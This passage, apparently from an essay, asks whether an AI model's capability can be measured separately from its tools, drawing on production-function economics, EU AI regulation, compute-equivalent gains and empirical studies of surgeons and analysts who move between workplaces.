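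Two later frameworks use the same words, but only one keeps their meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adopts Sharkey's definition and adds permissions as a further layer, which lets deployers restrict how a system uses an affordance it needs for its job. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) calls an AI agent's components and design its affordances, but counts executing code and altering the agent's permissions as capabilities, on the grounds that capabilities are a more holistic unit of analysis than particular tools. Under this usage, connecting a model to a program that runs code would seem to add a capability, whereas for Sharkey and colleagues it would only let the model exercise one it already had.

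The original meaning of "affordance" supports neither view. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers a particular animal. A ledge at an adult's knee height offers a seat to the adult but not to a toddler. An affordance in this sense depends on the abilities of whoever has it, so nobody could list a model's affordances without knowing something about its capabilities.

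The most consequential text that separates AI capability from access is the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. In the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has one list of model capabilities, another of propensities (what a model tends to do), and a third headed "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources". The glossary defines neither "capability" nor "affordance". The third list includes access to tools and computing power, but also weak security against theft, the balance between attackers and defenders, and a lack of explainability. None of its thirteen items is labelled as an affordance or an "other" source, so in practice the list holds whatever the first two left out.

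The chapter is also less consistent about the separation than its lists suggest. According to the glossary, versions of a model "with access to different tools" are still the same model. But when a developer compares models, "model" means a single version, so tools become part of what is compared. For instance, a developer can skip some steps for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. One condition is that no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations would materially raise the risk. That condition omits affordances, though a developer who had added a dangerous tool would probably fail the broader requirement that there be no other reasonable grounds for thinking the risk had increased.

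The AI Act itself separates capability from tools less strictly. *Recital 110*, an explanatory note in the Act, states that systemic risk increases with a model's capabilities and reach, and is influenced by its autonomy and access to tools. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents adds that a model's autonomy or tool use can determine whether it gets the "systemic risk" label, which brings stricter obligations.

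The code dates from July 2025 and remains voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and three weeks later it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

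### Capability without any tools

Nobody has ever observed a capability without some tools. A person doing mental arithmetic uses number words that other people invented, and a language model needs a computer and a prompt to produce anything. If capability means what remains without any tools, there may be nothing to measure.

It is also hard to define an AI system's capabilities separately from its tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin, on which a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". But whether a model would succeed can depend on its tools, so the circumstances have to be specified. Sharkey and colleagues count whatever a model could do with any hypothetical set of affordances among its "absolute capabilities". This is too broad for comparing models, because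 with a good enough hypothetical tool, a model would only need to be able to press a button. For example, six-digit addition would be an absolute capability of both a model that can add the numbers by itself and one that can only type them into a calculator.

Defenders of this view can reply that comparing skill only requires giving everyone the same tools, which is much easier to arrange than having them work without any. An employer can compare two typists by testing them on the same keyboard. Developers can likewise run two models in the same reference scaffold, with the same time limit, and attribute the difference in results to the models.

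Yudkowsky makes a related point about children who grow up without human contact and never develop normal intelligence. He argues that an ability can depend on an input and still belong mostly to the animal. For example, the part of the brain that handles vision needs light to develop properly, but the light doesn't contain the ability to see.

I think the reply works, but it proves only a limited point. The choice of reference tools can change the size of the gap between the novice and the expert but not their order, while for Ann and Ben it changes the order too. A fixed set of tools is therefore enough to rank workers or models in general only if the rankings mostly agree across the tools they will use. Checking this requires moving people between workplaces and models between scaffolds.

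A reference set also has limited use in showing that a model cannot do something dangerous. Sharkey and colleagues point out that tests of behavior can establish that a capability is present but can't conclusively establish that it is absent, since an untried tool or prompt might bring it out. They hoped that interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, would eventually help, for example by showing that a model has no knowledge of dangerous pathogens. In 2023 they described that research as at a very early stage.

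## The view that both must be kept, and when one number can replace them

Production economists usually keep skill and tools as separate inputs and estimate from data how the two combine. An employer can use the estimated function to work out what any pair of inputs would produce, and so what a better scaffold or a better bricklayer would be worth, without deciding how many of the 350 bricks were due to the man rather than the scaffold. For AI, this would mean measuring a model's capability and its affordances separately, and testing enough combinations of the two to estimate the function.

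Even a simple formula contains assumptions about that shape. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, propose a production function for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a long task step by step:

Y = A · f(K, L, M) · e^ε.

Y is the quality of the answer, A is the model's technological endowment, K is computing capital, L is the labor of people working with the agent, and M is the number of tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that the agent uses. The formula's last term stands for luck. Since A multiplies everything else, a model with twice the endowment produces twice as much at any level of the other inputs. The novice and the expert had equal percentage gains of this kind only when the elasticity was one, so the formula assumes something that experiments would have to test.

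He and colleagues point out that computing capital and tokens can replace each other, because a small model that writes out a long chain of reasoning may match a large model that answers at once. In other cases they are complements. The example counts a larger model as more computing capital, even though A is supposed to represent the model. Anyone fitting the function to data would first have to decide whether a model's size belongs in computing capital or in A.

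### Practices that pay only in combination

Firms can't measure some of their inputs on a scale. For example, a factory either trains its workers for several jobs or it doesn't. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, found a way to analyze such choices while studying factories that were moving from mass production to flexible production of many goods. These factories were changing their equipment, strategy and organization together. The method works for all-or-nothing choices because it requires only that the options can be ordered from less to more.

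In *Complementarities and Systems* (1994), Milgrom and Roberts call activities complements if doing more of some raises the return to doing more of the others. This is the weaker sense of the word. For two practices it means that

f(both) − f(second only) ≥ f(first only) − f(neither).

Rearranging the terms shows that the gain from adopting both practices is at least as large as the sum of the gains from adopting each alone.

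Improving only the workers' skills or only their tools can even reduce earnings. Suppose a factory earns 100 a day. With flexible machines and workers who know only one product, it earns 94. With broadly trained workers and the old machines, it earns 97, because the training costs money and the workers can't use it. With both changes, it earns 115. A manager who tried one change at a time would reject both. Milgrom and Roberts used this reasoning to explain why firms outside Japan that copied single features of Japanese management were often disappointed, while some firms that adopted many features at about the same time did well. They called their essay interpretive and did not estimate how much any feature contributed.

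Their theory also predicts that complementary practices will rise and fall together. If flexible machines get cheaper, a firm buys more of them, which makes broad training more worthwhile, and the training in turn makes the machines more worthwhile. This makes the function hard to estimate, because most factories in the data will have both practices or neither, and the few that have only one may be unusual in other ways. An economist who sees only the figures 100 and 115 can't tell whether the machines, the training or the combination made the difference. A researcher studying AI has the same problem if developers give good tools mainly to their best models.

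*The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of the empirical work on organizations, recommends studying many elements together instead of a few selected ones. This quickly becomes difficult, because ten practices that a firm can either adopt or not make 1,024 combinations. The theory makes the task a little easier, since a set of practices is complementary whenever every pair in it is, and ten practices form only 45 pairs. But each pair has to be complementary under every combination of the other eight practices.

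### Leontief's condition

So there is a practical reason to want fewer numbers. The economist Wassily Leontief worked out when one number can replace several variables without any loss. He published this in *A note on the interrelation of subsets of independent variables* (Leontief, 1947) and *Introduction to a Theory of the Internal Structure of Functional Relationships* (Leontief, 1947). According to *Separability* (Frondel and Schmidt, 2008), the Japanese economist Masazo Sono had introduced the idea independently two years earlier.

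The condition is easy to derive for two inputs and many tasks. Suppose a joint index J(A, T) loses nothing, so that anyone who knows the index can work out the output in every task. Output in task i is then some rising function of the index, Y_i = h_i(J). If a little more skill raises the index at the rate J_A, and the index raises output at the rate h_i′, the marginal product of skill in that task is h_i′ × J_A. By the same reasoning, the marginal product of tools is h_i′ × J_T. Dividing one by the other gives

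marginal product of skill / marginal product of tools = J_A / J_T.

The term h_i′, the only part specific to the task, has cancelled. Tasks may differ in how much a higher index raises output, but at any given levels of skill and tools, the trade-off between skill and tools must be the same for every task.

The converse also holds. Consider the curve showing all the combinations of skill and tools that produce ten units in one task. Along this curve, the firm replaces skill with tools at a rate equal to the ratio of their marginal products, which keeps output constant. If a second task has the same ratio at every combination of skill and tools, its output is also constant along the curve. The same reasoning applies at every output level, so the two tasks share all their curves, and output in the first task can serve as the index for both.

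Now take one task in which output is A^0.8 T^0.2 and another in which it is A^0.2 T^0.8. The ratio of marginal products is 4T/A in the first and T/(4A) in the second, so at every point the two differ by a factor of 16. The condition fails, and it is easy to find agents that no single index can rank:

| | A^0.8 T^0.2 | A^0.2 T^0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, few tools (16, 1) | 9.2 | 1.7 |
| Weak model, many tools (1, 16) | 1.7 | 9.2 |
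| Middling model and tools (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

An index that ranks the strong model above the weak one is wrong for the second task, and one that ranks it below is wrong for the first. The square root of A × T is 4 for all three agents, but this is right only for the last.

If an evaluator averages the two scores with equal weight, the strong and weak models tie at about 5.5. If the first task gets three quarters of the weight, the strong model leads by 7.3 to 3.6. The average therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agents. Most benchmark scores are averages of this kind. They work well for a customer whose work resembles the mix, but are less useful to someone who wants to know whether an agent can do one particular task.

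Fisher (1969) found in *Approximate Aggregation and the Leontief Conditions* that a good approximate index requires Leontief's conditions to hold approximately. The only exceptions are functions that behave more and more irregularly as the approximation improves. For ordinary production functions, then, an index can be nearly right only if the trade-offs are nearly the same across tasks.

Economists often just assume separability. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, write the output of a whole economy as

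Y = F(K, G(H, AI)),

where K is physical capital, including computers and robots, H is human cognitive work, and G combines human and artificial thinking into one cognitive input. Physical capital here plays the part that the task played above. The ratio of the marginal products of human and AI work depends only on G, so adding robots can't change how much human thinking an AI system replaces.

This is a reasonable simplification for a survey of taxes and transfers, but the kind of capital an economy has also matters. Human operators are more valuable relative to AI in a plant whose controls suit human hands and eyes, and less valuable in one that takes its commands through software. Although the formula might suggest otherwise, Growiec and colleagues combine only human and artificial thinking, and keep both separate from the machines that carry out the instructions. In their worked example,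 they assume an elasticity of substitution below one between the machines and the thinking. In the terms used here, AI capability and the hardware it acts through remain two quantities and are strong complements.

### A danger threshold is a curve

For a single task, Leontief's condition always holds because output can serve as its own index. But that index alone is not enough to predict the effect of a change in capability or tools. At an elasticity of 0.5, the strong model with poor tools (4, 1) and the weak model with good ones (1, 4) both scored 1.6. If both get tools of 4, the first rises to 4 and the second stays at 1.6, so calculating the new scores requires knowing both A and T.

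This affects how to set a limit on dangerous AI. Suppose a regulator wants to keep every agent below an output of 2 at some harmful task. At an elasticity of 0.5, the equal-weight function simplifies to 2AT/(A + T), which equals 2 when T = A/(A − 1). The following table shows how much access to tools a model of each capability needs to reach the limit.

| Model's capability | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
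|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 4 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each column traces a curve in A and T, and an agent is over the limit when it lies on or beyond the curve. A rule based only on capability replaces this curve with a straight line. If the rule allows every model with capability below 2, it allows one with capability 1.5, which goes over the limit once someone gives it tools of about 3. A rule strict enough to prevent this would also forbid a model with capability 4 and tools of 1, which stays below the limit if the elasticity is 0.5.

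The columns differ most at the ends. With an elasticity of 0.5, a model with a capability of 1 is safe whatever tools it gets, so a regulator could ignore the tools of weak models. With an elasticity of 2, no model is safe whatever tools it gets, and a model with a capability of 8 reaches the limit without any tools, so taking its tools away would not help. The regulator needs an estimate of the elasticity for the harmful task itself, and each kind of harm may have its own curve.

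Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggested that developers keep a "safety buffer" by starting protective measures at a capability level below the one they currently regard as hazardous, because people may later find ways to get more out of the same model. The curve shows how large the buffer has to be. If the best tools today are at 1.33 and the developer expects tools of 3 while the model is in use, then at an elasticity of 0.5 the capability limit has to fall from 4 to 1.5. A developer who expects no better tools needs no buffer of this kind. The size of the buffer therefore depends on a forecast about tools, which can't be obtained by testing the model alone.

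### When inputs move together

One number can also work when Leontief's condition fails, if the inputs always move together. If tools always equal skill, both tasks above produce exactly A. If tools are always four times skill, the tasks produce about 1.3A and 3.0A. In either case, A ranks every agent correctly in both tasks. The proportion can also vary, as long as each skill level comes with a single level of tools that rises with skill.

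The economist John Hicks proved a similar result about consumers in *Value and Capital* (1939). If the prices of several goods always change in the same proportion, economists can treat the group as one "composite commodity" and study total spending on it, whatever people's tastes are. Lewbel (1996), in *Relaxing Hicks-Leontief price aggregation by allowing overlapping groups of goods*, showed that much weaker restrictions on relative prices are enough if a good can belong to more than one group.

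Unlike separability, which is a property of how the inputs produce output, a shared path only describes how the inputs have moved so far, so an index that relies on it can be right for years and then suddenly fail. Suppose evaluators have only seen agents at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and they rank them by A. Then someone connects an old model with a capability of 1 to tools at level 16. The index still ranks it last, although it now produces 9.2 in the second task, more than twice as much as the agent at (4, 4).

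Capability and tools are likely to move together in ordinary business. By Milgrom and Roberts's argument, a better model raises the return to better tools, so a company that improves one will want to improve the other. But safety rules also have to cover cases where the two don't move together, such as when a thief takes a model's weights, a customer writes a better scaffold than the developer's, or a developer adds internet access to a model that has been on sale for a year.

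Economists learned about the limits of indexes from a long dispute over capital. A production function for a whole country seems to need one number for all its looms, trucks and blast furnaces, and from the 1950s economists in Cambridge, England, argued with economists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about whether such a number is meaningful. In the 1960s Franklin Fisher worked out when it exists, assuming that labor moves to wherever it produces most and that doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output. For the number to exist, firms can differ only in how effective their capital is. One machine at the first firm might do the work of two at the second, for example, but that ratio must hold however many workers operate it. Real firms differ in more complicated ways, and Felipe and Fisher (2003), who surveyed this work in *Aggregation in Production Functions*, called the problems "insurmountable".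 National production functions often fit the data well anyway, but Fisher's simulations showed that this can happen merely because labor's share of income has been roughly stable, even where no true aggregate exists. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the index is sound. Baqaee and Farhi instead allow as many separate factors as the problem requires and derive the economy-wide elasticities from information about individual producers.

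### Converting tools into training compute

The most serious attempt to put AI models and their tools on one scale uses training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as giving it a web browser, putting it in a scaffold or having it reason step by step. Published results used different tests, and nobody could say whether a ten-point gain in mathematics was a bigger improvement than a ten-point gain in general knowledge.

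To calculate the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement, an evaluator measures the performance of a model trained with compute C, first without the enhancement and then with it. The evaluator then estimates the compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to match the second result. The gain is C′/C. For example, if a model with a browser does as well as a model trained with five times the compute and no browser, the browser has a gain of 5.

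Davidson and colleagues calculated gains from other researchers' results, usually as lower bounds. Most of the enhancements had gains above 5 and some had gains above 20, while the one-time cost was typically less than 1 percent of the cost of training. In one of them, Toolformer, developers taught a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The model beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. These findings were useful in 2023 because most forecasts of AI progress at the time considered only the initial training.

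However, the measure's own data show that it fails Leontief's condition as a common scale. If one index of "effective compute" were enough, each enhancement would give the same gain on every test. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained further on examples and ratings from people, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests and none on many. Careful cleaning of training data, combined with taking the most common of many answers, gave more than 2,000 on two mathematics tests and more than 6 on two tests of science and engineering. Some of the spread may come from using lower bounds, since "more than 6" could in principle mean 2,000, but that can't explain the difference between a gain of more than 3,900 and no gain.

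The two tasks used earlier show how such differences arise. Suppose A is training compute and better tools raise T from 1 to 16. In the task A^0.8 T^0.2, the better tools raise output as much as doubling compute would. In the task A^0.2 T^0.8, matching the effect of the same tools would take 65,536 times as much compute, so extra compute is a poor substitute for them.

Better tools can also be worth different increases in skill to different models on the same task. At an elasticity of 0.5, tools of 4 raise the novice's output as much as quadrupling its skill with the old tools would. The expert produces 4 with the better tools. With the old ones, its output would stay below 2 however skilled it became, so no increase in skill could match the better tools. At an elasticity of 2, the same tools are worth a fourfold increase in skill to the novice and a 2.25-fold increase to the expert. They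 are worth the same to both only at an elasticity of 1. A single multiplier works only if better tools have exactly the effect of multiplying the model's skill by a fixed number, a condition that closely resembles Fisher's for machines.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the compute, since extra compute tends to help with everything, while a calculator helps with arithmetic. They also noted that reasoning step by step usually helps larger models more, but did not try to measure such interactions. They offered the measure as a rough guide to an enhancement's importance, and it works well enough for that. A further difficulty is that their list mixes changes to capability with changes to affordances. InstructGPT's extra training altered the model, a browser is a tool, and Toolformer combined the two.

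Later researchers have mostly moved away from the single multiplier. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a follow-up connected with the French organization SaferAI, tried to project the gains. It listed the measure itself and its reliance on an "ill-defined 'average task'" among its serious limitations. It recommended testing models directly on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and finding out how well enhancements combine.

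*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces a fixed multiplier with one that varies with the amount of compute. The paper is about better ways of training models, but tools raise a similar problem. In one comparison, reported in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the modern transformer design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, when training used 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 operations. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, although Epoch AI warns that this goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. By contrast, layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, helped consistently across model sizes, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

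Forecasters still use a single number. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in effective compute from initial training at more than tenfold a year, and cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that tools, prompting, scaffolds and similar enhancements provide a further threefold improvement. Multiplying the two gives about thirtyfold. This calculation is valid if the enhancements help by the same factor for models of every size and in every task, but the evidence above is against both conditions. The figure may still describe roughly how fast models and enhancements have improved in combination, because both have been improving together, but it would be a poor guide to what happens if one of them stops improving.

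### Tools that a better model can't replace

Any conversion of tools into training compute assumes that enough capability could make up for a missing tool. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tests this by training "student" models to do without a scaffold what a "teacher" model does with one. In the experiments, students the same size as the teacher still performed worse. Larger students, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. So some scaffolds have an exchange rate with training compute, which a developer could find by training larger students until one matches the teacher.

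For others there may be none. The paper proves that a scaffold running a search procedure can solve problems that a class of models restricted to short written reasoning can't. The proof assumes that circuits with a fixed number of layers can't solve certain search problems, such as finding whether a route exists through a network. The obstacle is the number of steps the model can take in sequence, so a student allowed to write more steps can overcome it. But time to reason is one of the affordances, so the developer has then replaced one affordance with another rather than converted a tool into capability.

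*Tool-to-Self* (2026) finds a different limit in models that answer questions about images. The paper measures the value of visual tools as the difference between the model's accuracy with and without them. During training, this difference rose to 6.4 percentage points and then shrank to 3.6, even as the model's scores kept rising, which suggests the model was learning to do part of the tools' work itself.

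The model could not learn to do everything the tool does. Software reduces each picture to a fixed number of pixels before the model receives it, while a tool may work on the original. To find out which gains the model could absorb, the researchers ran the tool again on the reduced picture. If the tool still corrected the model's answer, the reduced picture contained the necessary information, and the model could in principle learn to use it. If the tool no longer helped, the reduction had removed that information. A model of any size is unable to read a street sign that has become a gray smudge, so no amount of training compute is equivalent to the tool for questions about that sign. Training compute probably can't substitute for a web browser either when the question is about this morning's news.

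### Keeping two numbers in a forecast

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows how much can depend on keeping two quantities separate. The paper studies whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration without more computers or human researchers. Earlier models usually measured all research effort in one unit, so enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

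Tadepalli's model has two quantities instead. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" is how much research AI gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. The tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.61. At a rounder 0.5, if human researchers supply one unit of labor, AI supplies X units and AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output is

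R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²).

If AI can do half the tasks and supplies 10 units, output is 3.6. Making the AI ten times as efficient raises output only to just under 4, the most it can reach while people have to do the other half. Extending the AI to 90 percent of the tasks at the original efficiency raises output to 11. Raising capability alone also has limits, because the same computers then have to cover more tasks.

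In the long run, whether progress accelerates depends on the slower of capability and efficiency, because the return to research effort must exceed 1 for both. From recent data, Tadepalli estimates that return at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The average, 2.26, is well above 1, but the estimate for efficiency is barely above it, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of the simulations. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations, so Tadepalli concludes that better measurements of efficiency would help most in determining whether progress will accelerate.

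Tadepalli's two quantities are both properties of the software, so they don't match capability and affordance exactly. The affordance in the model is the stock of computers, which the model holds fixed. The model also multiplies efficiency by the number of computers to get a joint index, "effective compute". That index loses no information inside the model, because Tadepalli assumes that efficiency is the same on every task AI can do.

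In the model, capability and efficiency also both depend on one underlying level of technology, so a forecaster who knew that level could describe the state of AI with that number alone. Tadepalli still has to estimate separately how fast each rises as technology improves, and the forecast depends on those estimates. If a company made its models far cheaper to run without extending the range of research they could do, one level of technology would no longer determine both capability and efficiency, and the forecaster would need both numbers.

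## How people perform when they change hospital, firm or country

To estimate how people's skill combines with their tools, economists need to observe the same skill with different tools. They can do this when a surgeon operates at two hospitals or a programmer moves from India to the United States. Because the equipment, colleagues and routines all change at once, these studies can measure how much a whole workplace adds, but usually not how much of that comes from the equipment.

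### Worker, workplace and match effects

Economists divide a person's performance into three parts. The worker effect follows the person from job to job, the workplace effect stays behind and benefits whoever works there, and the match effect exists only in that pairing of worker and workplace. Lazear's example of Ann and Ben contains all three. Ann produces 7.5 at the tax firm and 4.5 at the programming firm, while Ben produces 5.25 and 5.75, so the average of the four outputs is 5.75.

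The overall average is 5.75. Ann averages 6 across the two firms, so her worker effect is +0.25, and Ben's is −0.25. The tax firm averages 6.375, so its workplace effect is +0.625, and the programming firm's is −0.625. Adding Ann's effect and the tax firm's effect to the overall average gives 5.75 + 0.25 + 0.625 = 6.625. She actually produces 7.5 there, and the extra 0.875 is the match effect. It is larger than either of the other effects, and because it exceeds the worker effect, Ann produces more than Ben at the tax firm but less at the programming firm.

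Researchers can run every AI model in every scaffold and fill in the whole table, but economists rarely see every worker at every firm. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, had records of more than a million French workers and 500,000 firms, and nearly all of the possible pairings had never occurred. The usual form of their model is

log wage = α + ψ + βX + ε,

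where α is the worker effect, ψ is the effect of the firm where the person works that year, X covers things like age, and ε is everything else, including any match effect. When somebody moves from one firm to another, α cancels out, so the average change in log wages among movers estimates the difference between the two firms' effects. If some workers move from firm 1 to firm 2 and others from firm 2 to firm 3, economists can also compare firms 1 and 3.

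Abowd and colleagues found that differences between people mattered more for pay than differences between firms. Some of their other conclusions did not last, such as the finding that large firms pay more mainly because of the people they employ. According to *Firm Wage Effects* (Kline, 2024), they solved their equations with an inaccurate approximation, which distorted these results.

The model adds the effects in logs, so if one firm pays a worker 20 percent more than another firm would, it pays every worker 20 percent more. This corresponds to an elasticity of one, where better tools raise the novice's and the expert's output by the same percentage. The model also assumes that people don't change jobs because a new firm suits them unusually well. If they do, the firm's estimated effect includes part of the gain from the match.

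Kline checked the model against the wage changes of people moving between particular pairs of firms and found it "remarkably accurate (albeit imperfect)". This is good evidence that the effects of worker and firm on pay can be separated. It is weaker evidence that their effects on output can be, since a firm that gets more from a well-matched worker may keep the gain instead of raising the worker's pay.

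### The bias when few people move

Economists often use these estimates to divide the variation in pay between workers, firms and sorting, which is the tendency of highly paid workers to work at high-paying firms:

Var(α + ψ) = Var(α) + Var(ψ) + 2 Cov(α, ψ).

The calculation goes wrong when few people move. Suppose two firms pay the same, and only one worker moves between them. If her pay happens to rise by 10 percent that year for some unrelated reason, the model's estimate will be that the second firm pays 10 percent more. Since average pay at the two firms is the same, the second firm's workers will also be estimated to be about 10 percent less able, which makes it look as if the higher-paying firm attracts worse workers.

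If a firm had a hundred movers, such accidents would mostly cancel out, but most firms have far fewer. Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?*, studied the United States and four European countries. Even among the American firms connected by movers, there were only about six moves per firm over six years.

The middle half of earlier estimates of firms' share of the variation in pay ranged from 15 to 25 percent. After correcting for the bias, Bonhomme and colleagues got 5 to 13 percent with one method and 6 to 16 percent with another. The corrected share due to sorting was positive in all five countries, whereas many earlier studies had put it near zero or below.

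Firms can matter a lot to the people who move between them even when they explain a small share of the variation in pay. Kline recommends looking at the size of firm effects, and reports that their standard deviation in the United States and Europe is around 20 log points. This means that a worker earns about 22 percent more at a firm one standard deviation above average than at an average firm. That spread would account for about 10 percent of the variation in pay in the American data that Bonhomme and colleagues used and 24 percent in the Swedish data. The shares differ only because American pay varies more for other reasons.

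### Surgeons who operate at several hospitals

Heart surgeons are useful to study because patient survival measures their output directly and many of them operate at several hospitals in the same months. Researchers can therefore compare a surgeon's results across hospitals without confusing the effect of the workplace with that of extra years of experience. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, used records of everyone who had coronary bypass surgery in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, covering more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. About 30 percent of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital in an average quarter.

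Huckman and Pisano describe a surgeon who lost 0.7 percent of his patients at the hospital where he did two thirds of his operations, and 6.8 percent at another. Even after adjustment for how sick the patients were, the second rate was five times the first. But they chose this case because it was so stark, and a few deaths either way can change one surgeon's rates a lot.

Their main test was whether recent practice carries over from one hospital to another. They predicted each patient's risk of death from the number of bypass operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, counting those at the same hospital and those elsewhere separately. They held constant the patient's condition and the past death rates of both the surgeon and the hospital. An increase of one standard deviation in operations at the same hospital was associated with a death rate 0.34 percentage points lower. The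 typical predicted risk was 1.8 percent. An increase of one standard deviation in operations elsewhere was associated with a difference of 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Huckman and Pisano considered two explanations. One is that the surgeon becomes familiar with the nurses, anesthesiologists and technicians, who usually belong to the hospital. A team that has long worked together can operate with very little talking. The other is that a surgeon who brings in many patients may have enough influence to demand the best nurses. Familiarity would be a skill specific to one hospital, whereas influence would give the surgeon better resources without any change in skill.

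To distinguish familiarity from influence, Huckman and Pisano added a measure of influence, the surgeon's share of all the hospital's bypass operations. It had the expected effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Practice at the same hospital still mattered, but the difference between its effect and that of practice elsewhere became statistically weak. In the published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), they call the evidence for familiarity preliminary.

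Surgeons may also take more patients to a hospital where they already get good results. Using the previous quarter's operations doesn't rule this out if a good fit between surgeon and hospital lasts for years. In that case, the pairing would still matter, but because of that fit rather than recent practice at the hospital.

The result partly supports the one-quantity view, because some of a surgeon's performance exists only at a particular hospital. But the surgeon's past record across all hospitals also strongly predicted outcomes, so some of the performance moves with the surgeon. An estimate of a joint function would need to include how long the surgeon and hospital have worked together, which separate measures of skill and equipment omit.

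The match effect was fairly small statewide. Huckman and Pisano estimated that having each of these surgeons operate only at their main hospital would affect about 1,400 patients a year and prevent about 12 of roughly 600 deaths.

### Star analysts who change firms

Security analysts study companies and advise investors on which shares to buy. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that star analysts who switched employers performed worse immediately and for at least five years afterwards, even though the job seems to need little equipment.

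The analysts' decline depended on where they went and who went with them. It was worst for those who joined weaker firms and those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms declined for only two years, and those who joined stronger firms or brought teammates along had no significant decline. Some decline was likely even without a move, because people who reach the top of a ranking have often been lucky that year, but luck doesn't easily explain these differences.

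The moves between equal firms are the most informative. The effects of the old and new firms should roughly cancel, so the drop in performance measures what the analyst lost by leaving a familiar place, and the two years suggest how long it takes to rebuild. At a stronger firm, better resources may make up for the same loss. Stronger firms may also be good at picking analysts whose skill carries over to a new workplace, since the analysts were not assigned to their new jobs at random.

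The results for teams make it harder to separate a worker's skill from the effect of the workplace. If we count whatever moves with the worker as skill, an analyst's colleagues count as skill when they come along and as part of the workplace when they stay. That is a problem for a firm that wants to hire one person. Hutchins, who treated a ship's navigation team and its instruments as a single thinking system, would probably tell the firm to evaluate the whole team. This works if the team always moves together, but many analysts moved alone, and we can't predict how they will perform without knowing what they can do without the team.

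Investors apparently saw part of the problem, since Groysberg and colleagues found that a firm's share price reacted worse when it hired a star from a more capable competitor than when it hired one from an equal or weaker firm. An estimated function would support the same judgment, because it would subtract the old firm's contribution before predicting how the star would do at the new one. Treating the star's record as a property of the star would miss that contribution.

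### Weaker surgeons gain more from good hospitals

The model of wages assumes that a good workplace helps everyone by the same percentage. *Should Top Surgeons Practice at Top Hospitals?* (Mourot, 2024) tests whether a good hospital helps all surgeons equally. The data cover 111,059 bypass patients on Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, who were treated by 2,911 surgeons at 1,167 hospitals between 2011 and 2017. Almost 40 percent of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital during those years.

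Only about 5 percent of the patients died within 30 days, and the average surgeon had 44 operations in the data, so a typical surgeon's record included about two deaths. That is too few to rate anyone reliably. Mourot therefore sorted the surgeons into five groups by their patients' survival, did the same for the hospitals, and estimated

chance of survival = surgeon group + hospital group + pairing + patient's condition + year.

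The pairing term measures the match effect for groups of surgeons rather than individuals. By this measure, the weakest surgeons gained much more from working at a good hospital than the strongest did. The strongest surgeons' patients mostly survived wherever they had their operations.

Patients choose their hospitals, which could distort the comparison if sicker people seek out better ones. Mourot adjusted for this using the distance from each patient's home to each hospital, and the results barely changed. Distance affects where people go but should have little direct effect on whether they survive a planned operation.

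A likely explanation is that hospitals differ mainly in how often patients survive complications. In an earlier study that Mourot cites, 24 percent of bypass patients had complications at hospitals with high death rates, compared with 21 percent at hospitals with low ones. Among patients with complications, 18.9 percent died at the hospitals with high death rates and 6.2 percent at the others. If 30 percent of a weak surgeon's patients and 10 percent of a strong surgeon's have complications, moving to the better hospital lowers the weak surgeon's death rate from 5.7 to 1.9 percent and the strong surgeon's from 1.9 to 0.6 percent. The move prevents three times as many deaths among the weak surgeon's patients because three times as many of them have complications.

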